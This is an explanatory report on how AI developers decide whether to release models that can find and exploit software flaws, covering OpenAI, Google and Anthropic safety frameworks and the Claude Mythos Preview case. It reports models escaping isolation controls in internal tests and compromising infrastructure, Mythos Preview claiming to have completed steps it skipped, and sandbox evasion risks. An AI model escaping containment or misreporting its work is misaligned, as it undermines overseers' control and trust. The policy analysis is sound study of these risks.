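# How AI developers decide whether and how to release models that can plan, code and find security flaws on their own

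## Why releasing a model that can find and exploit software flaws is a hard decision

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them over the internet. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can hold a conversation, answer questions and write programs. When connected to tools such as a command line, it works as an agent that plans a task, runs code, looks at the result and continues, sometimes for days, without anyone approving each step.

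By 2026, some of these agents could do work that previously only a small number of security specialists could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This ability had improved quickly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text.

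The developer of a model that can find and exploit software flaws must decide whether to release it, to whom and with which restrictions. Releasing it to everyone would give it to attackers too, but withholding it from everyone would leave the flaws in place until somebody else finds them. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to actors with no commitment to using them safely.

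### Flaws, exploits and sandboxes

All large programs contain bugs, and most are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a security flaw that somebody can use to steal data, crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes work, because a crash shows only that something is wrong, while an exploit has to make the program go wrong in one particular way, reliably, on someone else's computer. This difficulty has always slowed attackers down, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, and Mythos Preview reduced it considerably.

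The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not fixed. Even users who install every update are exposed to them.

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment for running code. It denies a program every resource except those it has permission to use, according to the glossary entry *Sandbox* from NIST, the US standards agency. AI developers test models in sandboxes as part of containment, which means keeping a model's actions inside the systems and permissions its developer has set. But a sandbox is itself software and has bugs, so a model that excels at finding vulnerabilities is harder to contain in one.

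Repairing software and attacking it require largely the same skills. To fix a flaw, a defender reads the code, works out which input makes it misbehave, and often writes a small exploit to confirm that the danger is real. An attacker takes the same steps, but then picks a target instead of writing a patch. OpenAI conceded that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

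In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many requests look identical whether they come from a defender or a criminal, and that the person asking may have been fooled. He still gives some weight to the argument that a clever enough model could tell the two apart. Restricting a model too much can also hurt defenders. While the AI company Hugging Face was fighting off an intrusion in July 2026, its responders first turned to a model from a leading US lab, but the model's restrictions on cyber work got in their way. They finished the job with an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026).

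### Two ways to cause harm

Misuse is harm that a user directs, as when a criminal asks a model for a way into a hospital's network and the model complies. Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge dangerous. Users can get past these safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers try to find jailbreaks first through red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems attack the safeguards so that the developer can repair them. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that it wrongly blocks.

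A model can cause harm without a malicious user by taking a misaligned action, meaning one that nobody authorised. For instance, it might break into a neighbouring system because its assigned task proves too hard. Checking customers' identities doesn't prevent this. Training the model to respect limits, containing it securely and monitoring its chain of thought can help. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions to catch unauthorised behaviour. Misuse and misaligned action can also mix. Mowshowitz expects some people to give a capable agent an aggressive, open-ended goal and let it run, and blame for the result would be hard to divide.

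OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a later model, treats the two as separate pathways to severe harm and adds that misaligned action is a risk during internal development as well as after release. This is because a model already acts on real computers while it is being developed. During much of its training, it practises tasks by running code on the company's machines. The company then tests its dangerous abilities, often with safeguards turned down, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Staff usually start using the model in their own work well before customers do.

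In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that only the company's own staff could use, so no decision about release could have prevented it.

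Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards) describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company held before letting its staff use an early version widely. It was the company's first such review, and a day is a short time to look for serious misalignment. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, thinks the decision on internal use was potentially the most important of all, because a badly misaligned model could do its damage from inside the company.

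### What a developer can take back

A developer's ability to reverse a release depends mostly on who holds the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Greater openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system but leaves the developer with less control over its risks. The options developers weighed in 2026 fall along much the same scale.

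A company that keeps the model for internal use only can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off at any time, but it can't undo damage the model has already done or take back stolen copies of the weights. Outsiders also don't get the model's benefits or a chance to look for its faults.

In a **limited release**, the developer gives chosen organisations or users access to the model, usually on servers it controls so that it can cut any of them off. But Solaiman notes that developers cannot fully monitor whether users share screens or passwords with outsiders, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker began with a hosted version. A partner that loses access also keeps any zero-day it has already found with the model.

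In a general release behind filters, any paying customer or the public can use the model, while classifiers block its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way in June, sending queries on cybersecurity and biology to a different model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). After such a release, the developer can still monitor use, set rate limits, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). These measures affect only future use. If a jailbreak works for a week before the developer fixes it, any exploits produced that week stay in circulation.

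**Trusted access** gives verified users, usually security defenders, abilities that the filters block for everyone else. Many of them then have fewer legitimate requests blocked by mistake, and the developer can withdraw one user's privileges without affecting anyone else's. The safety of this approach depends on the verification, because an impostor who passes it, or a thief who steals a verified account, gets the less restricted model.

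In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can run and alter them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot take back weights it has published. Anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away and pass the result on, and a corrected version protects only those who choose to install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the loss of monitoring, and the loss of the power to rescind access. The first three are a large part of why people want such models. Defenders can adapt one on their own machines without asking a provider's permission,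 as Hugging Face's responders found. Tse and colleagues also note that serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Developers have good reason to start with narrow access, since they can always widen it later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that, for open models, gradual access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards before releasing the weights, which is irreversible. The case for narrow access is weaker when rivals are close behind. Narrow access keeps the model from most defenders, and it does little to hold back attackers if they can soon get a comparable model elsewhere.

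### The custom of telling the maintainer first

Security researchers faced a smaller version of this problem long before AI. Someone who finds a vulnerability can publish it immediately, which warns users and attackers together, or say nothing, which leaves users exposed to whoever finds it next. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately and proposes a publication date. The two negotiate, sometimes through a third party, and then publish together, usually with limited detail. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as such a third party since 1988, and its guide *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls coordinated disclosure the best balance of the competing interests.

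By default, CERT/CC plans to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to reach the maintainer, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If the maintainer never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies whose products the flaw affects, sends a reminder and publishes anyway, so a company cannot keep a flaw secret by staying silent. But CERT/CC warns that publishing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. Even a finished patch doesn't protect users until they install it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) explains that for some household and industrial devices, installing a fix can mean physically replacing the device.

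Developers have released models first to the people who can repair software and later to everyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies and groups that maintain critical software before it offered any comparable model to the public. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but can later prove what the company knew and when.

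The usual practice for disclosing software flaws applies imperfectly to releasing a model, because an ordinary disclosure concerns one flaw, which a patch fixes. A model keeps finding new flaws, in software whose maintainers nobody has thought to contact, so there is never a date when all the fixes are ready and release is safe. The developer still has to pick a date, or choose safeguards to use in place of the missing patches.

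OpenAI had cybersecurity's debates over publication in mind when it first tried holding back a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared the model could be used for fake news, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters that February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, while four universities and institutes studied detection, bias and misuse. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model,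 OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) concluded that developers needed better frameworks for weighing such trade-offs, shared arrangements for risk analysis, and ways to communicate with one another before publishing. It also acknowledged that monitoring public forums could have missed misuse by states and other skilled actors.

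### Timeline of the 2026 cases

- **February:** OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity, the second-highest of its capability thresholds (levels of ability, defined in advance, that trigger required safeguards).
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported.
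- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the security incident involving Hugging Face.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a longer account of the incident.
- **1 September:** OpenAI rates its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first to reach that threshold.
- **6 October:** Anthropic expands its access programme for verified security professionals to three tiers.
- **November:** Concordia AI and Z.AI publish their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models.

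## The rules developers write for themselves before a release

Most frontier developers decide on releases under a written policy, usually called a safety framework. It lists the dangerous abilities the company worries about, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company needs once a model crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version as an if-then rule. The company measures how dangerous the model is and, separately, how well the safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and a company that can't meet that requirement should pause development or release until it can.

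A company with a finished model and rivals close behind has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough to release. If it has already published its safety standards, outsiders can at least see when it loosens them. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

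### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create a new kind of danger.

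A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

A model is Critical if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits across many "hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets.

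Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model with strong security controls while developing it. If the model is rated High for cyber ability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misaligned action before using it internally on a large scale. High ability in the other two categories doesn't trigger this requirement, which exists because a model that can get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

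For a Critical model, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had not specified them when it published this version in April 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out Critical ability in its Astra model that August. It paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, while other development continued.

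The route from a test result to a decision has several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests with scores, fixed beforehand, that indicate a threshold may have been reached. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming. The score informs this judgment but doesn't settle it.
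3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It sets out each plausible way the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision.

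The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse decisions. The Safety Advisory Group has much less power. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a release.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises this version for including the risk of misaligned action during internal use. But it criticizes the sections on safeguards for not stating how much assurance the company needs, which makes them a weak commitment. This criticism seems right, because two honest people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" a risk, and the framework gives the decision to the person running the company. The cyber thresholds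 are similarly vague, because nobody has said how many systems count as "many" or how hard a "reasonably hardened" target is to break into.

The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

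### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model itself can do, while Google's also depends on what attackers would do with it. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how much extra damage would follow, which they can't do from a score on hacking challenges alone.

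Google therefore sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to give it time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google again judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff must make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which the company reviews before an external launch.

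### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise than either company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) ruled out training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up the unilateral promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following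 those recommendations alone.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a lot about its competitors, and it acknowledges in the policy that it often won't.

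The policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- working with enough autonomy and access to sensitive systems that sabotage by the model could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating research, with AI research as the first test case

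None of them concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, explains that the company concentrates on a few risks, chosen mainly for their combination of likelihood and potential damage, and for how much AI adds to them. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

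Anthropic handles cyber misuse mostly outside the policy. Its generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals can apply for trusted access, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Cyber ability enters the policy indirectly, through the risk of misaligned action. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) noted that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. The update put the overall risk from misaligned action at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from general release, though no threshold in the policy required this.

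### What a Risk Report contains

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers its models together, including some that only its staff use, whereas a system card covers one model at the time of its release. For each of the four risks, the report describes what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It covers both the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already impose and the risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Anthropic must then explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

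The February report rated three of the risks very low and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned action in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the models' behaviour in a cyber evaluation by UK AISI, and says Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. According to the commentary, offensive cyber ability accounted for more of the change in the August report than anything else, although the report has no chapter on it and gives it no rating.

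The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide how it should affect development and release. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must both approve the report, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

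Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. At least 200 employees see the full text, so they have a chance to object.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, quoted the relevant passage and suggested improvements. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

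| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company could behave better or worse than it promised. The grading also involves judgment, and it holds a young industry to standards that older ones took decades to develop. The comparison with best existing practice avoids that last problem, because each practice behind the 54% had already been adopted by at least one AI company.

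Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks set out tests for a fixed list of dangers, usually including weapons and cyberattacks, but no process for noticing others. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track formally, such as acting for long periods without direction and undermining safeguards, though this list is also limited to risks that someone has already thought of. With capable agents, a company can therefore measure hacking skill very carefully and still miss an unexpected way a model will use it.

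Every company also scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Companies often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but attach no measurable condition. For important steps such as pausing development, most write that they "may consider" them or will act "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described research they hope to do. A framework with these gaps could permit almost any decision about a model with strong cyber abilities.

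### The case for flexible rules

Developers reasonably reply that precise rules go out of date quickly. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and found several small breaches. In one, it finished a round of tests three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

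Version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops detailed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". The company now prefers to state what a developer must argue convincingly and leave the method open. Anthropic says its threshold for automated AI research has been hard to make measurable, and it reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Cyber tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on hacking challenges in three months of 2025, so a test that distinguished safe models from dangerous ones that summer might no longer have done so by winter.

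Rigid promises can also lead a company to spend effort on the wrong things. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's lead drafter argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and admits that the company had let people think it was committed to pausing unilaterally. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about these constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. It adds that any benefit will depend on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react.

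These arguments work well for tests and technical safeguards, which become obsolete within months, but they are a much weaker justification for vagueness about who can stop a release. A company doesn't need new science to give a risk officer a veto or set up an internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues note that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Yet the median company scored 0% on having a dedicated executive for risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The typical company also fell further behind the best existing practice in governance than in any other area.

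Anthropic has tried to preserve some outside pressure by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals on which it reports its progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons filters, and Anthropic declared it complete in October, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. Outsiders can check a goal like this more easily than a promise to be careful, but Anthropic sets the goals, can change them and grades its own progress.

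### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is one of two laws that now give these documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

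The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents to address legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit the California and EU rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those rules. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and likewise addresses further legal requirements elsewhere. A company might therefore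 break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating the document that a regulator enforces.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its rules and holds it accountable for breaking them, but the developer still writes them. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Companies decide how to define High and Critical, which risks get a threshold, and whether the CEO makes the final decision. Governments can also influence a release more directly, as when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the US government's request.

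## Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept from general release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It was the company's first system card for a model it was withholding from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing later models and their safeguards for general release. In the meantime, its partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work.

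### How Anthropic reached the decision

Early results during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic gave its staff a first version on 24 February. In the following weeks, its testers found that the model could discover zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and write exploits for them on its own. The company concluded that these abilities would speed up attacks if everyone had them, and chose to give defenders a head start.

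In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as some people had feared, but they also became a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way eventually, after a rough period in which attackers could gain more than defenders if labs release models carelessly.

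To prevent misuse by its partners, Anthropic relied mainly on vetting them in advance. Its classifiers monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block any, so that defenders could use the model's full abilities. For later general releases of models with strong cyber abilities, the company planned to block clearly harmful work, such as writing computer worms, and in most cases exploit development too.

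### The evidence on cyber ability

Most of Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench set, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from short descriptions, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. This solid improvement would be a weak reason to withhold a model from general release.

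A test on the Firefox browser showed a much larger gap. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of Firefox, and five attempts per group to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times, according to Carlini and colleagues, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have worked as written against an ordinary user. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed them.

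The team also had the model search current software for flaws. One zero-day it found had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from these reviews to estimate more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 reports may not be typical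 of the rest.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the model did about as well as its rivals on simpler isolated tasks. Mythos Preview stood out more in a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

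It failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part rather than in the control systems. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. In May, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

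Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's primary reasons for limiting its release. They were most worried that the model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine those into a complete attack. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but could rarely exploit them.

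Two academic benchmarks that appeared after the decision support this. ExploitBench covers 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the engine's process, which no other model did even once with the same tools. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, though ExploitBench checked its results. Mythos Preview's lead would probably be short. One other model could also frequently exploit the core of the Linux operating system, and Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

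### Could weaker models do the same?

Critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering, as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes, and some argued that cheaper models could find the same flaws. The main evidence came from AISLE, a company that builds a rival system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap or openly available models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text), spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

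Fort had already isolated the relevant code, which is a large part of the work when a program has hundreds of thousands of files. The models were also poor at recognising safe code. When Fort gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A tool like that would overwhelm maintainers with false reports unless something else filtered them. Fort acknowledges both limits and argues that they support AISLE's view that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

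Commentators including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus cited the AISLE tests. The essay *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that people often took the tests to show much more than they did. It points out that AISLE gave its models hints along with the code and asked them only to describe how an exploit might work, whereas Mythos Preview built and ran exploits. Fort replied that the essay confused these small experiments with AISLE's actual record of finding zero-days, and that this record matches and sometimes surpasses that of Mythos. AISLE counts more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, so it has good grounds for saying that finding serious flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview.

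The decision rested mainly on the model's ability to build exploits, so this doesn't undermine it. Fort calls the exploits that Anthropic described "genuinely sophisticated" and thinks they are probably where Mythos Preview differs from the cheap models, but expects the gap to narrow once those models have proper tools. The Decoder reports that a second replication also didn't rule out an advantage for Mythos Preview in building exploits. If cheap models can already find flaws, writing exploits is a larger part of what still holds attackers back, which strengthens the case for restricting a model that does it well.

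Anthropic may have withheld the model partly as marketing. Mowshowitz thinks a bluff would have backfired quickly, since Anthropic had given public demonstrations and the largest technology and security companies had agreed to take part. This is a good argument that the claims weren't empty, but they could still have been exaggerated, because a company might join a free security programme without believing all the publicity. UK AISI's results are better evidence, since the institute had nothing to sell. They confirm a real advance, though against easier targets than Anthropic's announcement might suggest. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that it also liked the attention, which came two months before it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

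### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy has no cyber threshold, so the model's cyber ability, which worried Anthropic most, did not affect the company's finding under the policy that catastrophic risk remained low in all four areas. Anthropic was less sure that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold for automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

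Mowshowitz calls it alarming that the new policy failed to catch the danger. Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued a version of the policy that did not treat cyber as a major category, and he suggests that the company admit the mistake. He is also somewhat reassured that Anthropic acted sensibly without a rule forcing it to. In his view, everything depends on trust, because a policy would not save a company that would ignore common sense.

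The more favourable reading is that a safety policy sets a minimum, and a careful company will sometimes do more. That fairly describes what happened in April, but Anthropic had published no standard for this decision. It hadn't said how much cyber ability was too much for general release, or how good its filters would have to be before it changed its mind. It could have released the model a month later without breaking any promise. OpenAI's framework has vague cyber thresholds, but the company at least has to say whether a model has crossed them.

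### What happened inside Anthropic first

Keeping the model from the public did not reduce the risk inside Anthropic, where staff used it for coding, generating data and as an agent on long tasks. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a version as soon as it passed the tests run during training. During the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, the company kept the first usable version out of its agent tools while specialists ran about a dozen quick checks. They replayed a week of coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, but the specialists saw no consistent harmful goals, and Anthropic's research leaders let the internal rollout go ahead.

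The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic noticed only later, while monitoring its staff's use of the model. Anthropic explains that the worst actions were rare and tended to occur in very long sessions, which its automated tests could not imitate well. It adds that a small group of testers couldn't produce the variety of tasks that a whole company does, and that a one-day limit encouraged them to look for obvious failures. The company admits that when it first let staff use these early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed.

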